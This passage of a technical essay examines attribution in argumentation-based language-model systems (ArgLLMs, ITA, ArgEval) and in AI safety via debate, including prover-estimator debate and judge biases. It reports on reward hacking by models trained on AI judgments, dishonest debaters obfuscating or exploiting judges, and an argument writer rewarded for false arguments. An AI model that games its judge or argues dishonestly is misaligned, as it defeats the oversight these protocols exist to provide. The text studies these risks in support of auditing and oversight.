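In the bridge example, the arguments and their base scores were given. In several recent systems, a language model supplies both, and a gradual semantics computes the verdict from them. An auditor of such a system has a complete record of the calculation and can repeat it, delete arguments, and compute every attribution described so far. How the language model wrote and scored the arguments remains as hard to inspect as before.

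### Argumentative LLMs

Gabriel Freedman and colleagues presented argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, a system that judges whether a claim is true or false, at the AAAI conference in 2025. The system prompts a large language model for one argument for the claim and one against it. A larger version also prompts for one argument for and one against each of those arguments. The model then gives every argument a base score, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The claim starts at either 0.5 or a score assigned by the model.

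The smallest version is simple enough to solve by hand. If the claim starts at 0.5, the supporting argument has base score q and the attacking argument has base score p, then

σ = 0.5 + (q − p) / 2

With a threshold of 0.5, the claim counts as true exactly when the model scored the supporting argument higher than the attacking one. Removal and the Shapley value both give the supporter +q/2 and the attacker −p/2, so an auditor who has the two base scores learns nothing more from an attribution, which becomes useful only in larger graphs.

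A user who disagrees with the verdict on a claim can change a base score or add an argument, and DF-QuAD then recomputes the verdict. The correction applies only to that claim, because the system builds a new graph for each claim.

### Inference-time argumentation

ArgLLMs use a language model without further training, whereas Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train one for the task in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. Their system, ITA, classifies claims as true, false or uncertain. One model writes as many arguments for and against the claim as it judges convincing, and a second model, the scorer, gives each argument a base score. The claim's own base score is always 0.5, and every argument links directly to the claim. If the claim's final strength is 1/3 or less, the verdict is "false"; if it is 2/3 or more, the verdict is "true"; anything in between is "uncertain".

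The scorer is trained by comparing the claim's final strength with the correct answer (0, 0.5 or 1) and passing the error back through DF-QuAD to the base scores. The correction to each score is proportional to the argument's gradient-based contribution, so training computes these contributions even though no user sees them. Training also has the same weakness as these contributions, which shrink when several strong arguments attack the same claim. A lone attacker has a gradient of −0.5, but each of three attackers with base scores of 0.8 has a gradient of only −0.02, so training hardly corrects their scores.

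The model that writes the arguments learns by trial and error, with a reward that depends on how close the claim's final strength comes to the right range. A false argument that moves the claim's strength toward that range therefore brings the same reward as a true one.

Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One test set has 750 claims, split evenly among the three answers. The other has 1,746 real claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Because most of the AVeriTeC claims are false, the table shows the average of the success rates for the three answers.

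| System | 750 balanced claims | AVeriTeC claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, trained by reward | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments, all base scores 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Arguments, untrained model's base scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments, best trained scorer on the balanced claims | 0.677 | 0.460 |
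| Arguments, best trained scorer on AVeriTeC | 0.590 | 0.471 |

Without training, computing the verdict from a graph was about five percentage points less accurate on each set than asking the same model directly. Training the scorer closed most or all of that gap. The best direct system stayed slightly ahead on AVeriTeC, and the graph system's lead on the other set, 0.677 to 0.659, is well within the margin of error. Training the argument writer helped less. With the untrained model's scores, it raised accuracy from 0.585 to 0.591 on one set and from 0.406 to 0.426 on the other.

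Another weakness of the balanced set is that its uncertain claims come from a collection of debating topics, while its true and false claims come from a different dataset. The training claims have a similar split, so a scorer could gain accuracy by recognizing the kind of claim, without weighing the arguments any better.

### ArgEval

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed so that corrections carry over from one case to the next. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions and writes one general graph for each. Every argument has a base score and a condition, such as an age range. For each case, the model extracts only the facts that the conditions refer to. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions fail, along with anything that attacks or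 supports them, and DF-QuAD scores each decision.

A test of ArgEval used four clinical guidelines, 360 invented patients and nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An oncologist helped write and review the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. The best variant of ArgEval matched 88.2 per cent of the labels, compared with 86.3 per cent when the same model scored the treatments directly and 86.2 per cent for the best adaptation of ArgLLMs. This ArgEval variant generated about a quarter as much text as direct scoring.

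That comparison uses the best of eight variants, chosen after the results were known. Only two of the eight beat the direct method on that model, none did on the second model, and the worst variant matched just 44.3 per cent. The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe" and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every time. Dejl and colleagues also report how well the scores rank the treatments, which would expose such a system, and the best variant does well on that measure too.

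The ArgEval paper shows how a user could contest a recommendation by correcting one patient's output from a variant that matched 80.1 per cent of the labels. ArgEval had ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug. In the graph for high-dose radiotherapy, four supporting arguments outweighed two attacking arguments that rightly pointed to a lower dose for elderly patients. The correction slightly raised the base scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones.

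Surgery needed a different repair. The general graph already contained the right objections, but the program had removed them because the model had not identified them as applying to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Dejl and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts to be extracted. After both repairs, ArgEval matched 87.8 per cent of the labels across all patients.

This shows that a correction can spread under favourable conditions. The 360 patients differ in only five properties with a few values each, so a correction that fixes the verdict for one elderly patient will fix it for many others. The people making the corrections also knew the task and the labels well. A wrong correction would spread just as far, but they did not test that.

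### What the attribution settles

The two 2026 papers, ITA and ArgEval, don't report contribution scores for the arguments. Like ArgLLMs, they offer the graph with its base scores and final strengths as the explanation. An auditor who wants attributions has to compute them, but this is easy for ITA. When a claim starts at 0.5 and every argument links directly to it, DF-QuAD has no kink, deleting an argument is the same as setting its base score to 0, and the removal-based contribution equals the base score times the gradient.

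The attributions can still differ greatly because of redundancy. Suppose ITA writes three arguments against a claim, each with a base score of 0.8, and three for it, each with a base score of 0.7. The claim's final score is about 0.49, which means "uncertain". Deleting one attacker would raise that score by only 0.016, although each attacker has a Shapley value of −0.165. A user would have to refute all three attackers to get a verdict of "true", or all three supporters to get "false". Anyone who contests the arguments one at a time would see almost no effect and might conclude that the verdict can't be changed.

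These statements are all exact, and they hold regardless of what happened inside the language model. Freedman and colleagues call this property procedural faithfulness, meaning that the verdict follows from the arguments, scores, thresholds and semantics. A language model's written reasoning has no such guarantee, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

But the guarantee applies only after the arguments and base scores exist. Suppose ITA's only argument against a claim is false, but the model gives it a base score of 0.9. Every method will then correctly report that the argument had a large effect. The auditor learns that the argument mattered, but nothing in the record would help them find out that it is false, because ITA does not look up evidence.

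The attribution also can't explain why the model chose 0.9. Under ITA's scoring instructions, the model gives a single percentage that reflects both an argument's relevance to the claim and its accuracy. A true but irrelevant argument can therefore get the same low score as a relevant but false one. To tell them apart, an auditor would need two numbers, one for the argument's accuracy and one for its link to the claim.

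ArgEval has an advantage for auditors that its accuracy figures don't measure. It fixes the base scores before it receives any patient's description, so an irrelevant detail in the description can't affect them. Such a detail could still affect which facts the model extracts, but an auditor can check those against the description. In the adapted ArgLLMs, the model reads the description while it writes and scores the arguments, so any detail could influence the scores, and an auditor couldn't tell from the graph.

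An auditor also cannot find missing arguments through attribution. In ArgEval's mistake about surgery, the objections had dropped out of the patient's graph before the calculation began, so no attribution for that graph could have assigned them a contribution. Dejl and colleagues found the error by comparing the graph with what it should have contained.

### How reliable are base scores from a language model?

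The version of ITA that gives every argument a base score of 0.5 shows how useful the untrained model's scores are. In that version, the verdict depends only on how many arguments are on each side. A claim comes out as true if it has at least one supporter and no attackers, or one attacker and three or more supporters. A claim with two or more attackers can never come out as true.

This counting rule was right for 55.5 per cent of the balanced claims, compared with a third for guessing. Adding the model's own base scores raised that to only 58.5 per cent, a gain within the margin of error, and made no difference on AVeriTeC. So the untrained system's accuracy seems to have come mostly from the number of arguments it wrote for each side.

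The instructions make this likely, since they tell the model to write only arguments it finds valid and convincing, and none if there are none. A model that would judge a claim true may write four arguments for it and none against. That choice of arguments determines the verdict before the model assigns any base scores, but a list of contributions would make the verdict look like the outcome of a debate.

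The scores mattered more with a second small model, Gemma-4-E4B. The model's own scores raised accuracy on the balanced claims from 40.4 to 49.2 per cent, though accuracy on AVeriTeC fell slightly, from 37.0 to 36.4 per cent.

Freedman and colleagues also tested the base scores directly by having another model, GPT-5, reword arguments without changing their meaning and measuring how much the scores varied. For the untrained model, the average variance was 0.013, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. In the smallest ArgLLM, a change of 0.11 in one base score changes the claim's strength by almost 0.06. If the two arguments have base scores of 0.7 and 0.6, rewording one of them could reverse the verdict. Training reduced the variance to between 0.005 and 0.008.

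In another test, the models scored sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in order of quality. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with that order, where 1 is perfect agreement. The trained scorer with the best accuracy on the balanced claims, 0.677, had a correlation of only 0.709. A version also trained to rank arguments reached 0.921, but its accuracy on those claims was 0.584.

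A system can therefore learn to produce correct verdicts without learning to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Training rewards any base scores that lead DF-QuAD to the right answer, whether or not they measure the quality of each argument. An auditor who reads the scores as judgements of quality could be misled most by the system with the most accurate verdicts. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the test measures agreement between language models. GPT-5 produced the "correct" order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced it twice. Freedman and colleagues leave the comparison with human judgements to future work.

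Each ArgEval variant either sets the treatment's base score at 0.5 or lets the model choose it. In all eight pairs of otherwise similar variants, the match rate was lower when the model chose, in one case 44.3 per cent instead of 69.1. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high base score may still be wrong for a particular patient. Removal and the Shapley value don't cover the topic itself, which here is the treatment, so an audit that used only those two methods would miss the base score that seems to have lowered the match rate most.

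Better ways of asking the model for scores might help, but ArgEval asks for each score directly because, according to Dejl and colleagues, an earlier comparison found that this worked better than more complex methods. All the measurements above come from fairly small open models, and larger ones may score arguments more consistently.

### The choice of method

Even with reliable base scores, the method of attribution can decide which argument looks important. Kampik and colleagues apply their four functions to a film with a DF-QuAD score of 0.85, up from a base score of 0.79. Parts of this example have come up before, and the full results are:

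| Argument | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | +0.0514 | +0.0319 | +0.0447 | +0.176 |
| First actor | +0.0078 | +0.0078 | +0.0041 | +0.156 |
| Second actor | +0.0111 | +0.0111 | +0.0058 | +0.159 |
| Directing | +0.0078 | +0.0078 | +0.0112 | +0.156 |
| Writing | −0.0042 | −0.0042 | −0.0081 | −0.210 |

The complaint about the writing has the smallest effect of the five when measured by removal, because its base score is only 0.02, but the largest when measured by gradient. It ranks third by Shapley value. A studio could truthfully quote the removal effect of −0.0042 to show that the script had done no harm, and a critic of the script could as truthfully quote the gradient of −0.21.

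There is also some reason to doubt the base scores in this example. They come from software that finds opinions in Rotten Tomatoes reviews and combines them so that the film's final strength matches the site's own rating. A different set of base scores might have matched that rating equally well but given the arguments different contributions.

### The choice of semantics

The gradual semantics also affects the attribution. These are the removal-based contributions in the original bridge example under three rules:

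| Semantics | Crack report | Sensor log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | −0.375 | −0.125 | 3.0 |
| Quadratic energy | −0.132 | −0.032 | 4.1 |
| Euler-based | −0.087 | −0.012 | 7.5 |

The report comes first under every rule, but its lead over the log more than doubles between the top row and the bottom one. In other graphs the order itself changes, even when the rules agree about the verdict. Take a claim with a base score of 0.5, two attackers of strength 0.8 and one supporter of strength 0.4. The claim ends at 0.22 under DF-QuAD and at about 0.20 under quadratic energy, so ITA's thresholds would make it false in both cases. The removal-based contributions are:

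| Semantics | Each attacker | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | −0.080 | +0.200 |
| Quadratic energy | −0.226 | +0.064 |

Under DF-QuAD, the supporter has the largest effect, because if either attacker is removed, the other still has most of their combined effect. Under quadratic energy, each attacker has more than three times the supporter's effect, and deleting one would raise the claim's score to 0.43 and change the verdict to "uncertain". Two auditors using different semantics could therefore agree on the arguments, base scores and verdict but disagree about whether a single attacker was decisive.

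An auditor might rerun a system's graphs under a second rule to see whether the findings hold up. This is reasonable for ArgLLMs but not quite fair to ITA, because its scorer learned base scores that work with DF-QuAD. When Freedman and colleagues switched to quadratic energy, they retrained the scorers. Neither rule was better throughout, but the results changed by up to ten percentage points. One scorer's accuracy on the balanced claims rose from 0.584 to 0.680.

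### The choice of wording

A language model also decides whether to express an objection as one argument or several. Suppose an attacker of strength 1 brings a claim down from 0.5 to 0 under DF-QuAD. If the model states the same objection twice in different words, both times at full strength, the copies behave like the two inspectors' reports. The claim stays at 0, but the attribution changes:

| | Single argument | Each of two copies |
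|---|---|---|
| Claim's final strength | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Gradient | −0.5 | 0 |

When an argument is below full strength, adding a second copy of it also changes the claim's final strength. One attacker of strength 0.8 lowers the claim's strength to 0.1, and two copies lower it to 0.02. ITA's argument writer is instructed to give only "unique" arguments to prevent repetition, but two arguments can be worded differently and still rest on the same fact.

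Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, give an example in which this matters more than they point out. They work for a database company and a maker of air-conditioning equipment, and they invented the case to illustrate a procedure for reviewing decisions by AI agents. An air handler has broken down, and the agents argue about whether its sensor drifted or a damper linkage came loose. Each explanation gets a margin, the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. (The rule is none of the five above: it adds and subtracts strengths, squeezes the result through a curve and repeats this ten times, because the arguments attack and support one another in cycles.)

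Before any human review, the sensor explanation wins by 0.907 to 0.839. Two of its three supporting arguments, a fault code and a note that the sensor was replaced, come from the same warranty record. Akhtar and Freeman say that such repeated evidence could inflate a margin. Under their formula, if we merge the two arguments into one, the sensor's margin falls to about 0.08, even if the merged argument has the highest possible base score. The linkage explanation then wins easily, so the first verdict depended on counting one record as two arguments.

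### What an audit report should state

Akhtar and Freeman propose storing the evidence, every argument with its base score and final strength, the scoring rule and its settings, the versions of the model and its instructions, and every change that a reviewer made. An auditor can then recompute the verdict without running the language model again. They have not measured whether such records improve decisions, and they note that a decision can be fully reconstructable and still wrong. But no attribution is possible without most of this information. A report that presents the attribution to other people should add the following:

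- The semantics, including any thresholds. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, the accuracy of one version of ITA on the balanced claims fell from 0.581 to 0.538, while its result on AVeriTeC rose from 0.468 to 0.485. The report should also give the verdict before any rescaling. In another of Akhtar and Freeman's examples, margins of 0.045 and 0.044 appear on the screen as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could mistake for high confidence in both.
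- The method of attribution and the question it answers. "The writing contributed −0.21" is misleading if the reader takes it for a share of the rating.
- The meaning of "absent". In the air-handler case, one argument for the sensor explanation cites a service bulletin that doesn't cover this unit. Deleting the argument lowers the sensor's margin to about −0.04, but setting its base score to 0 only lowers it to about 0.65, because under this rule an argument with a base score of 0 and no attackers or supporters still has a strength of 0.5.
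- The source of the base scores, including the topic's own. If a model assigned them, the report should name the model, quote its instructions and show how much the scores vary when the model scores the same arguments again or in other words. Akhtar and Freeman warn that scores from a model are uncalibrated and can vary between runs. Where the same model wrote and scored the arguments, as in their demonstration software, the report should mention that too.
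- The groups of arguments that the auditor tested, and how the auditor chose them. Arguments that cite the same document are the obvious place to start. If the auditor deleted arguments only one at a time, the report should say so, because then a column of zeros is compatible with any amount of redundancy.

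## Could attribution show what moved a debate judge?

An auditor of a computed verdict at least knows the rule that produced it. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge is usually a person or a language model that reads the arguments and decides by a rule nobody has written down.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such debates as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so systems trained to win should learn to argue honestly. In 2018 the idea had been tested only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and nobody knew how well human judges would do.

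This kind of training rewards whatever moved the judge. That may be a sound argument or a confident tone, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

### How well judges do

Two recent studies asked judges for an answer before and after the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments.

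| Judges and topic | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, little-known developments | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, little-known developments | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known developments | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Both studies also tried consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. People's accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in the first study and from about 51 to 49 per cent in the second.

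The gain from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between the two statements would give 50 per cent and the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but most of the other model judges showed no gain comparable to the human judges'.

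Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when debate helps a model judge. In their debates on programming and logic problems, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge treated its disagreement as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

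Debate is also starting to work as a training method. Models that train on another model's judgments often learn to get favorable judgments without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives what Carro and colleagues call the first evidence that debate reduces it. They add that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

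Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured part of that problem in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. Changing only how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the experimenters kept only debates in which the change had already swayed at least one of six model judges.

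These experiments show what moves judges on average, but not which argument moved a particular judge. Whether attribution can show that depends on how the verdict is produced. The judge might score separate subclaims, and a gradual semantics would then compute the verdict from those scores. The judge might instead decide freely, with someone fitting a graph to the debate afterwards. Or the experimenters could delete arguments from the transcript and have it judged again.

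### Scoring only the subclaims

Suppose the judge of the bridge debate reads the crack report and the sensor log, gives each a base score of 0.5, and lets DF-QuAD compute the verdict. Attribution is then exact, as it is for systems that compute verdicts from a graph, because we know how DF-QuAD combines the evidence.

The judge can still be swayed while scoring. Suppose slick presentation raised the log's score from 0.4 to 0.5. The attribution would not separate the extra 0.1 from the rest of the log's credibility. But if a second group of judges scored the same log rewritten in plain words, multiplying the difference in scores by the log's gradient would give the presentation's effect on the verdict. The gradient is −0.25, so the presentation would have lowered the claim's score by 0.025.

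This arrangement also prevents the judge from using anything the graph can't represent. For example, a judge who notices that both inspectors copied the same memo can only lower their scores, and has to work out by how much.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents the protocol closest to this arrangement. It addresses a weakness of debates in which one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and asserts that no interval contains a factor. Both sides can quickly confirm that the number isn't prime, but neither can find an interval that contains a factor, so the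 honest side can't point to the mistake.

In the new protocol, a prover answers the main question and an estimator states a probability for the answer. The debate then goes through several rounds:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, with a fixed rule that derives the claim's truth from theirs.
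3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims. On average, the prover gains reward if these new estimates move the claim's probability in the direction that the prover predicted, and loses reward if they move it the other way.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges one small question directly. The estimator never has to locate a flaw. With ten intervals, it can give each a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor, and the prover can't do much better.

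An honest prover faces the opposite danger, that the estimator could be badly wrong about the main claim and hide this by being slightly wrong about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition. A rule is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated.

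This resembles a limit on gradients. We can check how closely by taking the gradient of the claim's probability with respect to each subclaim's probability, treating errors as independent and starting from the true answers. The gradient is 1 or −1 if getting that subclaim wrong would by itself change the outcome, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule and true answers | Sum of gradients, ignoring signs | Smallest possible ρ |
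|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all required, all true | 10 | 10 |
| Ten reports, any one sufficient, all true | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of many studies, two thirds favourable | 0 | 4 |

The last row is an example from the paper. No single study can change the majority. But suppose that, with probability 4ε, a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong together. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability ε, but the majority disappears with probability 4ε.

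At the true answers, stability is at least as strict as a limit on the gradients. If several subclaims could each change the outcome alone, their errors might never coincide. The claim would then be wrong with probability ε times the number of those subclaims, so ρ must be at least that number, which is also the sum of the gradients. Stability also covers errors that happen together, which gradients don't reflect for the same reason they don't reflect the two inspectors' redundant reports.

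The limit fails away from the true answers. Suppose a claim depends on the majority of 101 studies, all of them in fact favourable. The smallest possible ρ is 101/51, or just under 2. If an estimator gives every study an independent probability of 0.50, the claim also gets 0.50, but if every study gets 0.51, the claim gets about 0.58. The claim's probability rises about eight times as much as each study's, although ρ is less than 2. Stability limits how far an estimate can be from the truth, not how steeply it changes, and with every study at 0.5 it only requires the claim's chance of error to be below 0.99. An auditor would still need the gradients to find out which of an unsure estimator's probabilities matter most.

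Even near the truth, the limit weakens as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4, an error of 1 per cent in the subclaims can become 4 per cent one level up, 16 per cent after two levels and 64 per cent after three. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level. For a debate with d levels of splitting, it is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so with three levels it is 1/16 if ρ = 2 and 1/256 if ρ = 4.

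An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Stability affects only an honest prover's chances of winning, since the estimator can stop a dishonest prover even without it. However, the protocol rejects some true claims. An honest prover who splits a real prime's possible factors into intervals will also lose, because the argument looks the same as the dishonest one.

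Under the protocol, the human judge settles only one small question, so there is little about the judge to explain. The rules and the estimator's probabilities determine everything above it, and an auditor can recompute those. But the work is theoretical, and it is still unclear how to build these ideas into language model training.

### Fitting a graph to a free decision

Most debate experiments let the judge decide however they like. One could still turn the transcript into a QBAF afterwards, compute the topic's final strength, and attribute that strength to the individual arguments.

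Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, show how hard the first step is. They built QBAFs from 511 arguments in three European Parliament debates to check whether summaries preserve the balance of a debate. Experts in EU politics labelled a test set of 481 pairs of arguments by whether one argument attacked the other, supported it or did neither. Two experts agreed on 76.6 per cent of the pairs. The most accurate language model in the main results matched the experts' labels on 74 per cent, and the cheaper model that built the graphs matched 68 per cent.

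If its errors were independent, the cheaper model would get every link on a three-link path right only about 31 per cent of the time. Mistaking one attack for a support reverses the sign of every contribution that passes through that link.

The base scores are also assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues gave every speaker's argument 0.2 because this produced reasonable results in early trials, and they report that other values hardly changed their comparison of summaries. An attribution for a judge would depend on such values much more. Suppose a judge gives the claim that the bridge is safe a score of 0.125. The chain under DF-QuAD fits this score perfectly with very different base scores:

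| Report's base score | Log's base score | Claim | Log's removal-based contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Each row gives a correct attribution for its own graph, but at most one row can describe the judge, and we can't tell which from a single verdict. The judge may not have used anything like DF-QuAD either. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, some judges checked the critic's objection and others merely repeated it, but a graph would contain the same attack in both cases.

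We could tell the three rows apart by asking the judge for a verdict without the log. The verdict on the claim would stay at 0.125, rise to 0.25 or rise to 0.5, depending on which row is right. We should trust a fitted graph as a description of the judge only if it predicts such changes, and checking that requires having the debate judged again.

### Deleting arguments and judging again

We can apply removal to the transcript itself, without a graph. We delete an argument, show the rest to the judge, and compare the new verdict with the original. The difference shows how the argument affected the actual judge, including any effect of its tone.

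However, deleting an argument's text has less predictable effects than deleting its node. In a QBAF, deleting the crack report also cuts off the sensor log, but a reader who still sees the log's unusual strain readings may suspect a crack anyway. A later rebuttal may also quote the deleted argument, restoring it. Deleting an argument together with all its replies avoids this, but it measures the effect of the whole group.

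Judges can't forget an argument they have read, so each version of the transcript needs new judges. If about half of the judges accept the claim, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points takes about 385 judges per version, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A debate with ten arguments has eleven versions, including the full one, and would need more than 4,000 judges. Liu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. With 369 judges, they could establish the average effect of their four types of presentation, but not the effect of any single type, although the estimates ranged from 7 to 11 points.

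Deleting larger units makes the method more practical. Elasky and colleagues removed all the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in the judges' performance, so almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Because this result is an average over many debates, it would not show whether rebuttals led judges to the right verdict in some debates and the wrong one in others.

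Re-judging could also test whether a judge follows instructions. One set of instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* asks the judge to ignore persuasive language. We could rewrite an argument in plain language, keep its content the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

A deletion experiment needs to keep the judge's raw responses as well as its verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), model judges debated their verdicts with each other, and one weak judge's accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points when it debated a stronger one. But the software stored only the verdicts. It recorded option A when it couldn't read a judge's first answer, and kept the previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. Without the raw responses, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the debate. In a deletion experiment, an unreadable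 answer could similarly be mistaken for the effect of removing an argument.

### Attributing a model judge's verdict to its context

Re-judging is much cheaper with a model judge. If the experimenters can read the probability the model assigns to each verdict, one call per version gives a graded result without sampling noise, and the ten-argument debate needs eleven calls.

The same problem arises whenever a language model answers from documents in its prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls it context attribution, which means finding the parts of the context that led the model to a particular statement. The method deletes different combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results.

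*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines how many model calls attribution needs. Deleting each of n parts in turn takes n calls. The paper gives an algorithm that estimates the results of all n deletions to within about ε, using a number of calls that grows as √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on n. It also proves that no algorithm in this setting can do fundamentally better.

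The algorithm masks the model's attention to vary each part continuously between present and absent. It makes small random changes to all the parts at once, measures how the output responds, and extrapolates to the effect of removing one part completely, so most parts are never fully deleted. This requires access to the model's internals. It also requires the output to respond smoothly. Liaw and colleagues call this condition "stability", but it is unrelated to ρ-stability. Their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with the condition.

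The reduction in calls probably doesn't matter for debates. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215 calls before constant factors, so direct deletion needs fewer calls for a transcript with forty arguments. The method helps when n is in the thousands, for example when each word counts separately. Masking also adds another meaning of "absent", and Liaw and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to mask.

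Deleting one argument at a time misses redundant arguments in a transcript, as it does in a graph. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared single deletion with the Shapley value for choosing which passages to keep in a prompt. It found single deletion reasonable on a small budget but less accurate.

A model's prior knowledge also complicates attribution. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after training on documents that also appeared in the prompt. With one 8-billion-parameter model, four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after training, with agreement between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero because the model would have given that answer anyway.

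Trinh and colleagues count this low score as a failure, since a user might discard good evidence. For a debate judge, the low score seems right, because an argument that repeats what the judge already believes doesn't move the judge. But a reader can't distinguish it from the score of an irrelevant argument. Recording the judge's answer before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, would help. GPT-5.2 was already right about 85 per cent of the time, so in many of its debates the honest side had no wrong answer to correct.

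### Do scores help people find a faulty step?

Even if the judge or a supervisor sees an exact attribution, it doesn't show which arguments are false. People still have to check the arguments, and can use the scores only to decide where to start.

Research on similar aids gives reasons for caution. In experiments published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the weight of each feature, which in a linear model is the gradient with respect to that feature. They predicted the model's output better than people who didn't see the weights, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

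Debate research contains similar warnings, though none involves attribution scores. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked solutions less often, by tens of percentage points, once a critic had spoken. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so made more mistakes. An official-looking table of contributions might affect judges in the same way.

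*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who received a recommendation with an explanation either relied on it too much or dismissed it without enough thought. The paper instead proposes showing people several hypotheses, ranked by a QBAF, with the evidence for and against each, and suggests attributions as one way to explain the ranking. It is a position paper and offers no evidence yet that people would decide better this way. A debate already presents a case for each side, but showing the judge a computed verdict with each argument's contribution would bring back the recommendation, unless the judge decides before seeing the scores.

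A checker needs to know where a mistake is likely as well as where it would matter, so it might also help to show how much the verdict could vary given the uncertainty in each argument's base score. In the bridge example, the report and the log both have a gradient of −0.25. If the report's base score could reasonably be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the verdict could vary by 0.025. If the log's could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the verdict could vary by 0.15, so the log is the better one to check. The equal gradients don't show this, and the removal-based contributions favour checking the report instead.

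### An experiment with a planted falsehood

No published experiment appears to have given QBAF attributions to debate judges. One could be fairly simple. The experimenters take debates with ten subclaims each and a known graph, and make one subclaim false in each debate. Judges give a first verdict and then have time to check three subclaims against their sources. Finally, they name the false one and give a second verdict. There are four groups:

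- The first sees only the transcript.
- The second also sees the graph.
- The third sees the graph with removal-based contributions.
- The fourth sees the same numbers shuffled among the arguments.

The shuffled numbers control for the possibility that seeing any numbers makes people look harder. If the third and fourth groups find equally many false subclaims, the attribution itself didn't help.

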